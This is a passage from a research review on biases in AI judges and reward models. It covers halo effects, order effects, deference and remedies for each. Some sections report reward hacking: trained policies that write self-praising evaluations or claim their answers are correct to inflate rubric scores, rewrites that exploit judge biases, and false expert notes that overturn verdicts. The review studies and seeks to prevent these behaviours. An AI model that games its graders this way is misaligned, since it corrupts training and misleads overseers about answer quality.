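The models' accuracy varied over the debate without steadily rising or falling. With worked examples, they were most accurate in the middle, the opposite of what one would expect if they attended mainly to the beginning and end. But the debates averaged only 13 arguments, so each quarter held about three, and a correlation between rankings of three items is very unstable.

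Accuracy in a given quarter doesn't show whether the models rated the arguments in that quarter too high or too low. The study also did not collect the models' verdicts on the debates. With those verdicts, researchers could check whether each model's ratings differed from the formal scores in ways that favoured the side it chose, because an argument's formal score never depends on which side is winning.

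The other experiments lack even these ratings. The growing confidence of Prasad and Nguyen's debaters fits a coherence shift best, since the organiser assigned the sides and the debaters moved away from the truth. Judges' responsiveness to persuasive writing is enough to explain the effects of rhetoric on Liu and colleagues' participants and of skilled advocates on model judges. Xu and colleagues' result fits deference and majority pressure. The first speaker's advantage in the detective stories, if it is real, could come from a coherence shift, too much weight on earlier beliefs, or both.

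The detective debates would be well suited to testing this. In the versions that use jargon or fallacies, one side presents the same facts in different language and the other side's speeches don't change. New participants could rate each piece of evidence in the unchanged speeches, some after reading the opponent's plain speeches and others after reading the altered ones. The opponent's jargon gives no better reason to doubt that heels leave marks in a carpet. If people who had moved towards the side with the jargon rated the heel-mark evidence lower, a coherence shift would be the most likely explanation.

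## Studies of scoring by several criteria and of reward models

Many AI judges score an answer on several criteria, which developers list in a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give each quality its own score, from atomic rubrics, which break the task into yes-or-no checks. Both kinds rely on the judge to assess each criterion independently of the others.

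That assumption allows another test for something like a coherence shift. In the libel case, students' opinions were largely unrelated at first but became closely correlated once they had reached a verdict. Similarly, if a judge's overall impression of an answer influences its score on each criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect, the scores should be more closely correlated than the answers warrant. The overall impression here corresponds to the lean, and the criteria to the arguments.

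A correlation between scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often occur together. A student who organises an essay well probably also has good grammar. To measure a halo effect, researchers first have to estimate how closely the scores would correlate without one.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each model marked every essay three times. It scored each of the five official competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, giving all five scores in a single response. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

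The halo estimate starts with a statistical model that predicts each score:

log-odds of score level k over level k − 1 = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − repetition effect − threshold for k

The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. For each judge, Sunkavalli correlated the residuals for every pair of competencies and averaged the ten correlations. Suppose the statistical model predicts 120 for all five competencies of an essay. A judge that gives 160 for all of them has five positive residuals, and doing this often produces a high average correlation. Giving 160 for grammar and 80 for argument does not raise the average.

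People who had marked two sets of English essays, numbered 7 and 8, provided the comparison.

| Comparison | Halo in model judges | Halo in trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
| Both on English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

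The first row shows the comparison that Sunkavalli registered. The models' mean halo of 0.264 exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10, which suggested that the models' halo was at or above the human range. But the models and the people had marked different essays, in different languages, on different criteria.

Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the models mark the English essays on the same traits the people had marked. This time, no model on either set showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people. Sunkavalli concludes that no credible evidence shows the effect is larger in models than in people, and regards the question as open.

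The second comparison doesn't show that people are worse, either. Their scores were the same in both analyses, but their estimated halo rose from a range of 0.00 to 0.26 to a range of 0.36 to 0.59. This is probably because eleven of the thirteen markers in the second analysis were models, so the estimate of each essay's quality came mostly from the models' scores. If a person thought an essay was better than that estimate, all of that person's scores for it would be above the prediction, which would look like a halo.

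The models' figures have the same ambiguity, because a judge that honestly disagrees with the others about an essay's quality will also have correlated residuals. In the Brazilian data, such disagreements over particular essays accounted for about 14% of the variation in total scores.

A further experiment avoids some of this difficulty by changing how the judges worked. Six of the cheaper models marked 125 essays again, with a separate request for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Scoring the competencies together therefore seems to raise the correlation. The cause could be the earlier scores, the presence of the other criteria in the prompt, or random variation that affects a whole response. The remaining 0.16 can't come from earlier scores, because the separate requests didn't include any.

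### Earlier scores and later ones

A judge might form an overall impression before it writes anything and let that impression affect every score. Or it might start without a strong impression, give a high first score, and then adjust the later scores to match. Correlations between the scores can't distinguish these two processes.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in one response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-4 barely separated the two qualities, but the correlation doesn't show that the first score influenced the second.

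Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence from first to last among the four scores, this time using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's agreement with the experts on coherence fell from 0.400 to 0.368. The drop is small and could have many causes, such as the judge losing track of the summary.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order of the criteria more systematically. Six judges scored stories on six criteria and summaries on four, with the criteria rotated so that each appeared equally often in every position. The order had a statistically significant effect on the scores.

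Because only the order changed, this is good evidence that order affects scores, but it doesn't show that one score influences the next. A judge might become stricter as it works down any list, whatever scores it has already given. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to raise or lower the first score while keeping the answer, the criteria and their order the same.

Kapetanovic and colleagues came closest to this when they showed judges a random score from a supposed earlier attempt. With 4 out of 5 as the pass mark, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 points for GPT-4.1. In a separate test on a company's data, a false earlier label changed 10% of correct judgements to that label. General strictness can't easily explain a shift towards one particular wrong label.

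This design shows that an earlier judgement influenced a later one. However, both judgements answered the same question, so the judge may have deferred to the first. A high score for clarity gives much less reason to raise a score for accuracy, so it could have less influence.

### Answers that exploit a rubric or a reference

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two related biases. In criteria entanglement, a judge gives similar scores on different criteria even when the answer is weaker on some of them. In solution fixation, the judge relies too heavily on a reference solution and penalises valid answers that differ from it.

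For each bias, another model rewrote the answers to exploit it. In creative writing, a rewrite succeeded if it raised the judge's score by at least half a point. The table compares the success rates with the rate for unaltered answers.

| Judge | Unaltered answers | Rewritten to exploit entanglement | Rewritten to exploit fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 45% |
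| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 19% | 38% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 8% | 34% | 53% |

The entanglement rewrites raised the success rate by 14 to 26 percentage points, with the largest increases in the two reasoning models. The effect was weaker for role-playing dialogues, where judges deducted points for specific faults. Success there ranged from 9% to 28%, compared with 4% to 15% for unaltered dialogues, and the rewrites had no effect on GPT-4o-mini.

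These figures count rises in an overall score, so they can't show whether an earlier score influenced a later one, or even how closely the separate scores moved together. Li and colleagues limited how much a rewrite could change a story, but a rewrite that really improved the story would also count as a success.

Solution fixation is more like the experiments with hints, because the reference shows the judge what a good answer looks like. In one test, judges had to find the error in a solution to an Olympiad mathematics problem. In 47% of the rewritten cases, QwQ-32B missed an error it had previously found, compared with 11% of the unaltered cases. It may have reinterpreted the faulty step to fit the reference. It may also have deferred to the reference, accepting anything that resembled it with less checking.

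### Whole rubrics and single criteria

If scoring criteria together creates a halo, it should also change the verdicts on individual criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash assess essays, chatbot replies and other texts, first one criterion at a time and then with the whole rubric in one request.

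The format changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Some of these changes were noise, because repeating identical whole-rubric requests on a sample of texts changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts. On that sample, the share of verdicts changed by the format was 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points higher than the share changed by repetition. The two main runs were eight days apart, so a model update could also have contributed.

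Accuracy changed much less. Of the 27 comparisons with human labels (three judges on nine sets of texts), four showed a significant difference, 16 showed accuracy within the five-point margin for parity, and seven were inconclusive. Two of the significant differences favoured the whole rubric and two favoured single criteria. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two favouring the whole rubric remained significant. Both were on essays by learners of English, where Luna gained 5.9 points and Gemini 6.1.

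Luna's gain was uneven. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax and from 12% to 26% on vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Luna generally marked these essays too harshly. If it was least harsh on cohesion, this pattern could have arisen because its scores for the different criteria moved closer together. This is only a possibility, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not report correlations between the criteria.

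Accuracy is also a poor test for a halo effect because the human labellers may show the effect themselves. In one set of chatbot replies, human labels for correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. A judge that let a single impression determine both scores could match these labels better than one that assessed each quality separately.

Li and colleagues found a different problem with judging on many criteria at once. Judges who looked for faults in role-playing dialogues this way found no more than about 15, even as the true number rose to 20. Judging one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judges reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. Limited attention could explain the missed faults without any halo effect.

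### From scores to a reward

Training usually needs one number for each answer, so developers combine the scores. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a single request asks the judge to mark every criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). The reward is the weighted average of these marks:

reward = Σ weight × mark / Σ weight

Scores from 0 to 10 can be combined in the same way once they are divided by 10. Suppose a judge scores two reports on the warehouse fire for clarity, accuracy, completeness and use of evidence, in that order and with equal weights. Report A is very clear but otherwise mediocre. Report B is harder to read but better on the other three criteria.

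Now suppose the judge has a small halo effect, so that it adds 0.1 to each later score for every point the clarity score is above 5. These numbers are made up.

| Criterion | A, no halo | A, with halo | B, no halo | B, with halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Completeness | 6 | 6.4 | 7 | 7 |
| Use of evidence | 6 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Reward | 0.675 | 0.705 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

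The halo turns a 0.025 win for B into a 0.005 win for A, although no score changed by more than 0.4. If the judge marked accuracy first and clarity last, the same rule would help B instead, and B would win 0.7225 to 0.6825.

A halo this small would be hard to detect. If the four scores were otherwise unrelated and varied equally, their average correlation would be only about 0.05. That is lower than any estimate for a model in the essay audit, although those estimates may include genuine disagreements about quality.

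The halo also changes how much a policy gains by improving. An extra point for clarity adds 0.0325 to the reward instead of the normal 0.025, because the three later scores rise too. With ten criteria and the same halo, an extra point on the first criterion would add 1.9 times as much as it should.

By contrast, a slight push leaves most pass-or-fail marks unchanged, but if it turns one near miss into a pass, a reward based on four equally weighted criteria rises by 0.25.

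*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the general problem as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. A bonus shared by every answer does little harm if training only compares answers. A halo is more dangerous because it gives some answers a larger bonus than others, and the policy can learn to produce those answers.

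Xu and colleagues found that merely reordering the entries in real rubrics changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. That range includes all effects of order, and a halo effect may account for little of it.

### What trained policies exploit

Early impressions would distort training only if judges let them affect later scores and policies learned to create them. The evidence for both is indirect.

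Generative reward models write an explanation along with their verdict, but the explanation may not reveal when they decide. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of producing it. *R-Align* (2026) describes reward models that choose the right answer for the wrong reasons, and *Judging the Justification* (2026) likewise warns that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. A judge could behave this way whether it commits early or decides at the end and explains itself badly.

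There is better evidence that policies exploit rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training on clinical consultations raised the rubric score but made answers worse on criteria that the reward left out. Two other judges compared answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did in nearly all of them. The trained model wrote four times as much, so it may simply have covered more of the rubric's points. In dialogue and creative writing, both judges preferred the trained model, so training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse.

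Some policies learn to praise their own work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier report of models that wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained models gained credit by claiming their answers were correct. The researchers had a judge regrade 3,082 suspect answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. Regrading lowered the average score, which had been 0.83.

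A claim of correctness could create a good impression that raises the scores on every criterion, which would be a halo effect. The judge could also accept the claim as evidence for each criterion separately, which would raise the same scores without a halo effect. Moving the claim from the end of an answer to the beginning would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the judge scored each criterion as it read.

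The claim that policies will learn to write impressive openings because of a halo is therefore only an inference. The overclaim fraction from *Rubric Dropout* could help to test it. This is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects. If policies were learning to exploit first impressions, the fraction should rise during training, mainly in answers with impressive openings, and should fall when researchers replace those openings with plain ones.

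## Changes to protocol and training that might help

Simon argued in 2004 that courts could reduce the errors that coherence shifts cause. He examined four aspects of the trial and concluded that the legal doctrine in each rests on mistaken ideas about how people think. Knowing where those ideas go wrong would let courts design better procedures.

Developers of AI judges can change procedures more freely than courts can. They can run the same judge many times, with no memory of earlier runs, and they can retrain it. But a remedy for order effects may do nothing about deference or the re-rating of evidence.

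### Judging both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers or speeches, and then average the results or count a contradiction as a tie. If a judge simply adds a bonus to whatever comes first, each side gets the bonus once and the bonuses cancel out.

Averaging over both orders of evidence can also limit the damage from a coherence shift. Suppose a judge discounts any evidence against its lean by 30%, and the evidence is worth +2 for wiring and −1 for arson. The judge ends at 1.3 if the wiring evidence comes first and 0.4 if it comes second. The average, 0.85, favours the right side but is slightly underconfident, since a Bayesian would end at 1.

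This stops working if the judge leans the same way in both runs. Suppose it first reads a case summary worth +2 for wiring, then a wiring speech worth +1 and an arson speech worth −3.5.

| Order of speeches | Bayesian's final log-odds | Final log-odds of a judge that discounts contrary evidence by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring first | −0.5 | +0.55 |
| Arson first | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The evidence favours arson, but the judge chooses wiring both times. Its consistency might even make a developer more confident in the wrong verdict.

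Real judges also make many errors that swapping the answers doesn't change. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared pairs of answers from a difficult benchmark called JudgeBench. On the pairs where swapping made no difference, their first verdicts matched the benchmark's reference answer 60–69% of the time, so at least three in ten of these stable verdicts were wrong. The match rate was 47–51% on the pairs where swapping changed the winner.

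Judging both orders doubles the number of requests. To reduce the extra requests, *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple probe on each model's internal activity just before its first verdict. The probe predicted which verdicts would change if the order were swapped, and outperformed a method that didn't use the activity. A developer with access to a model's internals could run the second order only where the probe predicts a change.

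Counting contradictions as ties can also leave many comparisons undecided. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small and a large Gemma 4 model choose the better argument in 15,000 pairs that people had rated. The small model failed to pick a consistent winner in 33.5% of pairs, and the large one in 10.7%. When they did pick one, the two models agreed with people about equally often (78.5% and 80.4%), although the large model decided more of the difficult pairs.

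Swapping the order is harder in debate and critique. If the second speech in a debate answers the first, reversing them puts the reply before the claim, and a critique makes little sense before the work it criticises.

### Simultaneous speeches and a single verdict

If both debaters write at the same time, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, neither can answer the other or tailor a speech to the other's within a round. A developer can therefore swap the order in which the judge reads the two speeches. However, the judge sees no replies until the second round, and whichever speech it reads first can still incline it towards one side and lead it to re-rate what follows.

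Writing simultaneously could also help when models discuss a question among themselves, because no agent could adopt an earlier speaker's answer in the first round. Xu and colleagues tried personality instructions instead. Making the strong model less agreeable restored some of its influence, while varying how extraverted the agents were mainly changed the length of their explanations. These groups had no separate judge, so the results don't show how one would respond.

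Another option is to ask the judge for a verdict only after it has read everything. In the Polish criminal cases, both GPT models showed a smaller recency effect when they gave no interim verdict. Waiting probably won't prevent re-rating, though. Simon et al. (2004) note that most of the shift in the earlier libel experiments came before people openly committed to a decision. In the theft case, the shifts were about the same size with and without an interim verdict.

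Without interim verdicts, researchers can't see when a judge reached its conclusion, and debaters can't address its doubts. If the judge is a language model, researchers can avoid the first problem by copying the conversation at any stage, asking the copy for a probability and then discarding the copy. The judge that gives the final verdict never sees the earlier answers.

### Scoring each argument separately

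A more direct way to prevent re-rating is to have a fresh copy of the judge rate each argument without seeing the rest of the case. A fixed rule then combines the ratings.

In the warehouse fire, each copy could estimate how much more likely one piece of evidence would be if faulty wiring had caused the fire than if arson had. If the two causes were equally likely to begin with, adding the logarithms of these ratios gives the final log-odds. These ratings are made up.

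| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, wiring to arson | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector had complained about the fuse box | 3 to 1 | +1.10 |
| A neighbour saw the lights flicker | 2 to 1 | +0.69 |
| The owner had raised the insurance | 1 to 2 | −0.69 |
| A laboratory found a trace of solvent | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| Total | 3 to 4 | −0.29 |

The total corresponds to a 43% probability of wiring. The order doesn't change the sum, and no copy leans toward an answer in a way that could affect its rating.

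However, the sum is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose the inspector complained only because the neighbour had reported the flickering lights. The two arguments then rest on one observation. If the neighbour's account adds nothing to the complaint, the correct probability of wiring is 27%.

Rebuttals that explain away other evidence cause a bigger problem, because debate relies on them and the fixed rule would ignore them. Suppose the wiring side produces an invoice showing that cleaners used the same solvent in the warehouse that afternoon. On its own, a cleaning invoice favours neither explanation, so a fresh copy gives it a score of zero and the probability of wiring stays at 43%. But the invoice explains the solvent, so the solvent should no longer count towards arson. Without the solvent's −1.39, the total is +1.10, which is a 75% probability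 of wiring.

A developer could have one copy of the judge rate the solvent and the invoice together. But someone would have to decide which arguments to group, and a judge could start to favour one side while reading a long group. Debaters might also learn to split one argument into several, because each part would add to the total.

Scoring items separately has had mixed results in simpler tasks. It roughly halved the halo effect in the essay audit, but Rao and Callison-Burch found it made little difference to accuracy. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained some judges to compare two answers and others to score each answer alone. They tested both kinds on PPE Correctness, which contains about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions.

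The small judge that scored answers one at a time gave the correct answer a higher score in 53.8% of pairs and tied the two answers in 9.4%. The best small judge that compared answers picked the correct one in both orders on 43.9% of pairs and contradicted itself on 28.7%. The first judge's lead comes from leaving fewer pairs undecided. If a coin toss settled every tie and contradiction, both judges would be right about 58% of the time.

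On JudgeBench, the judge that scored each answer separately was about 3 points ahead by the same calculation. With larger models, it was no better on either benchmark. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that seeing only one answer makes it harder to learn fine distinctions. Their judges scored whole answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well a judge would rate single arguments from a debate.

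### Coherence graphs solved outside the model

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, keeps the connections between arguments but leaves the final calculation to a separate program. A language model extracts the main propositions from a text, then gives each related pair a weight from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent). The program divides the propositions into an accepted group and a rejected group, choosing the division with the highest coherence:

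coherence = −Σ weights of the pairs that the division separates

Suppose propositions a and b agree with each other (+1), and both conflict with c (−1 each). Accepting a and b while rejecting c separates two conflicting pairs, so the coherence is 2. Accepting a and c while rejecting b separates one agreeing pair and one conflicting pair, so the coherence is 0.

The weights stay fixed while the program looks for the best division, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. But the language model could still lean towards one conclusion when it assigns the weights, especially as it produces the whole graph from one prompt in Huntsman's method. Rating each pair in a fresh context would prevent this, but 20 propositions would need 190 separate ratings. Huntsman usually combines 25 to 50 versions of each graph to reduce random variation, which already takes a lot of computation.

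Swapping the accepted and rejected groups doesn't change the formula's result, so the formula can't determine which group is right. In one of Huntsman's examples, drawn from the February 2025 meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelenskyy, the program split six propositions about ending the war in Ukraine into two groups of three. Huntsman chose between the groups by treating one proposition, about Russia occupying Ukrainian territory and breaking agreements, as an established fact.

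Maximising coherence can also reproduce the problem it is supposed to solve. In the earlier four-node model of the fire, the best division puts the solvent with the arson verdict and the fuse-box complaint with the wiring verdict. Accepting the wiring verdict then means rejecting the solvent evidence completely, however convincing it seemed on its own. The method makes this step visible and repeatable but doesn't prevent it.

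Huntsman gives some evidence that models can assign sensible weights. One test used the 1988 decision of the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, who had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. Huntsman compared GPT-4's weights with those an expert had assigned by hand, and preferred GPT-4's in the four cases where the two sets differed most. The other examples, such as the arguments in *Brown v. Board of Education*, illustrate the method but don't measure whether it makes verdicts more accurate.

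### Instructions to the judge

Changing the judge's instructions takes almost no effort. Bessis and colleagues tested three additions to the instructions in the Polish criminal cases, with 720 trials for each combination of model and instruction. The table shows how much each addition changed the recency effect, in points on the ten-point guilt scale.

| Added instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
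| Answer as an impartial legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| Take time and reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Be prepared to justify the rating with details of the case | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's recency effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth of its average of about 1.5, and the instruction to prepare a justification increased GPT-5.2's by 0.39 points, roughly doubling its average of about 0.4. An interim verdict also raised GPT-5.2's final ratings more when the model was told to act as an expert or to prepare a justification. Both models had to answer with only a number, so GPT-4o could not write out the careful reasoning it was told to do.

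A judge could also argue against its own view before deciding. He et al. tested a milder version, a critical-thinking system prompt that encouraged models to challenge their prior beliefs. The average Martingale Score across all their experiments, including debates, was 0.075 without a system prompt and 0.072 with this one.

When single models reasoned about forecasting questions, the average fell from 0.031 to 0.018. Nearly all of that drop came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. In debates, the average fell from 0.092 to 0.041 on the r/ChangeMyView questions but rose from 0.123 to 0.165 on paper reviews. The debate scores are imprecise, so neither change is strong evidence.

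Asking the judge to write out the case against the answer it favours might work better than a general reminder to be open-minded, because the judge would have to restate the evidence against that answer. But it might write a weak case and become more confident. A strong case might lead it to abandon a correct answer, since models can overreact to disagreement. In debate, the opposing debater already provides this case and has a reason to make it persuasive.

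Brown and colleagues tested four defences against their false expert's note, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The last column below shows what their results imply for a judge that is right 80% of the time before it reads a note contradicting each of its verdicts.

| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 71.6% |
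| One-line warning not to defer to stated verdicts | 5% | 12% | 78.4% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 71.0% |
| Advice based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 76.2% |
| Second check that overturns unsupported failing verdicts | 16% | 29% | 73.0% |

The one-line warning works best here because the judge starts with four times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. The warning loses more than half of the helpful corrections, so it would do more harm than good for a judge that is right less than about 58% of the time. Brown and colleagues consider these results optimistic because they wrote the warning and the advice knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

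The warning is meant to reduce deference, but the flip rates don't show whether it also stops a judge from reinterpreting borderline evidence to fit the note. Brown and colleagues want judges to trust an earlier verdict only when their own investigation supports it.

A developer could instead hide the note from the judge and combine the two opinions afterwards, weighting each by its reliability. The judge then couldn't defer to the note or re-rate anything because of it, but the note also couldn't prompt the judge to make a useful new check.

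### Training on a Bayesian's answers

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian. In each of the main task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user preferred, and can use this to work out how much the user cares about each feature.

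This task is simple enough for a program to calculate what a Bayesian would recommend. Qiu and colleagues trained one version of a model on the Bayesian's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and another on the flights users preferred.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared the two versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices. The original model was close to chance (33%). Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either trained version. Order therefore had little effect on either, but the version trained on the Bayesian's recommendations reached much better conclusions from the same evidence.

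The user's choice may be a worse training target because the evidence doesn't always point to it. If someone has picked the cheapest flight three times, a sensible assistant recommends a cheap one next, even if the user then chooses differently.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences. The estimates were more accurate in the model that had learned from the Bayesian. Transferring these estimates to the other model improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the first model's, so the other model was also worse at turning estimates into a choice.

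This kind of training could correct both a wrong prior weight and the misrating of evidence, because it teaches an AI judge to reach the right conclusion from everything it has read. But nobody can calculate the Bayesian verdict in most real disputes. Developers could write artificial cases with known probabilities, though a judge trained on them might not learn to weigh evidence such as a trace of solvent. The flight task also has no advocates trying to mislead the assistant.

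### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Whitehouse and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reduce order effects. They trained judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a deliberately worse one. In one version of the training, the judge received a reward only if it chose the better answer in both orders. Researchers often evaluate judges by the same standard, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls consistent accuracy. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on PPE Correctness.

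| Training | Average accuracy in a single order | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One order of each pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the judge both orders during training made it more consistent only when the reward required consistency. This joint reward cut contradictions by 8 percentage points but did not improve average accuracy. The judge was right in both orders more often, but the figures imply that it was also wrong in both orders 3 to 6 points more often. On the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, though, the joint reward raised average accuracy by about a point.

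Later work also trains judges to be consistent. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards judgements that stay stable across different ways of evaluating the same answers. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a judge to consider several perspectives before deciding, and that judge was more consistent than models five times its size.

A judge rewarded only for consistency can earn the reward without weighing the evidence properly. A judge that blames every fire on wiring could earn it, because it never contradicts itself. So could the judge described earlier that read the case summary and then chose wiring in both orders.

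Also requiring the right verdict rules out these cases, but the reward still depends only on which side wins. If the evidence favours arson by 3 units of log-odds and a biased judge counts it as 1, the judge still favours arson and gets the full reward. Training corrects the bias only in cases close enough for the bias to change the winner. Such cases may be rare when each pair contains a deliberately worse answer.

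*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar criticism. When the reward depends only on the verdict, every word of the judge's reasoning gets the same credit, and the judge gets no direct guidance on how to choose and weigh its criteria. The paper proposes that judges learn from written feedback, such as an explanation of which criterion was decisive. That could address misweighing more directly, if the people or models writing the explanations had not re-rated the criteria to fit their own verdicts.

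De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. They trained the small Gemma 4 model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma and ethical framework, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged every pair in both orders. It received a reward for arguments that won, and contradictory judgements counted as ties.

Training rewarded the quality of the arguments, but the model's own decisions also became more consistent. On a separate set of difficult dilemmas, reversing the two options changed its choice in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When people asked for advice, it also accepted their framing of the problem slightly more often.

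The same training made the model less consistent as a judge of arguments. It failed to pick a consistent winner in 47.3% of the pairs that people had rated, up from 33.5% before. Reducing order effects on one task therefore may not reduce them on another. These experiments and those in *J1* used pairs of finished answers or arguments, so a debate with replies would be a further test.

This kind of consistency may not require training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, its choices on the difficult dilemmas changed with order in only 2.1% of pairs. But with the examples, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of requests for advice, compared with 5.2% without them.

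### Training on the Martingale Score

He et al. propose using the Martingale Score as a training objective, so that a model would lose reward if its starting beliefs predicted how those beliefs changed. They suggest checking whether this also makes the model's forecasts more accurate.

Training on the score alone would be risky, because a judge that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero. Because the score covers a whole set of questions, a judge could also offset entrenchment on some topics by overcorrecting on others. Random errors in the initial beliefs also lower the score, so training could reward a judge for stating its initial beliefs erratically.

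Adding a reward for accuracy would discourage these shortcuts. Forecasts can be scored for accuracy, but many disputes have no agreed answer, and a score that needs no answer key would be most useful for those. A score of zero also would not guarantee that the judge weighed the evidence correctly, because the judge could discount its earlier beliefs and underrate contrary evidence by amounts that cancel out.

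A reward meant to discourage re-rating would have to use the ratings. A developer could randomly make copies of a judge lean toward opposite verdicts, then reward them for giving the same rating to evidence that the lean has no bearing on. But the judge might learn to report stable ratings and decide on other grounds. Calculating the verdict from the ratings with a fixed rule would prevent that, but would bring back the problem of arguments that depend on one another.
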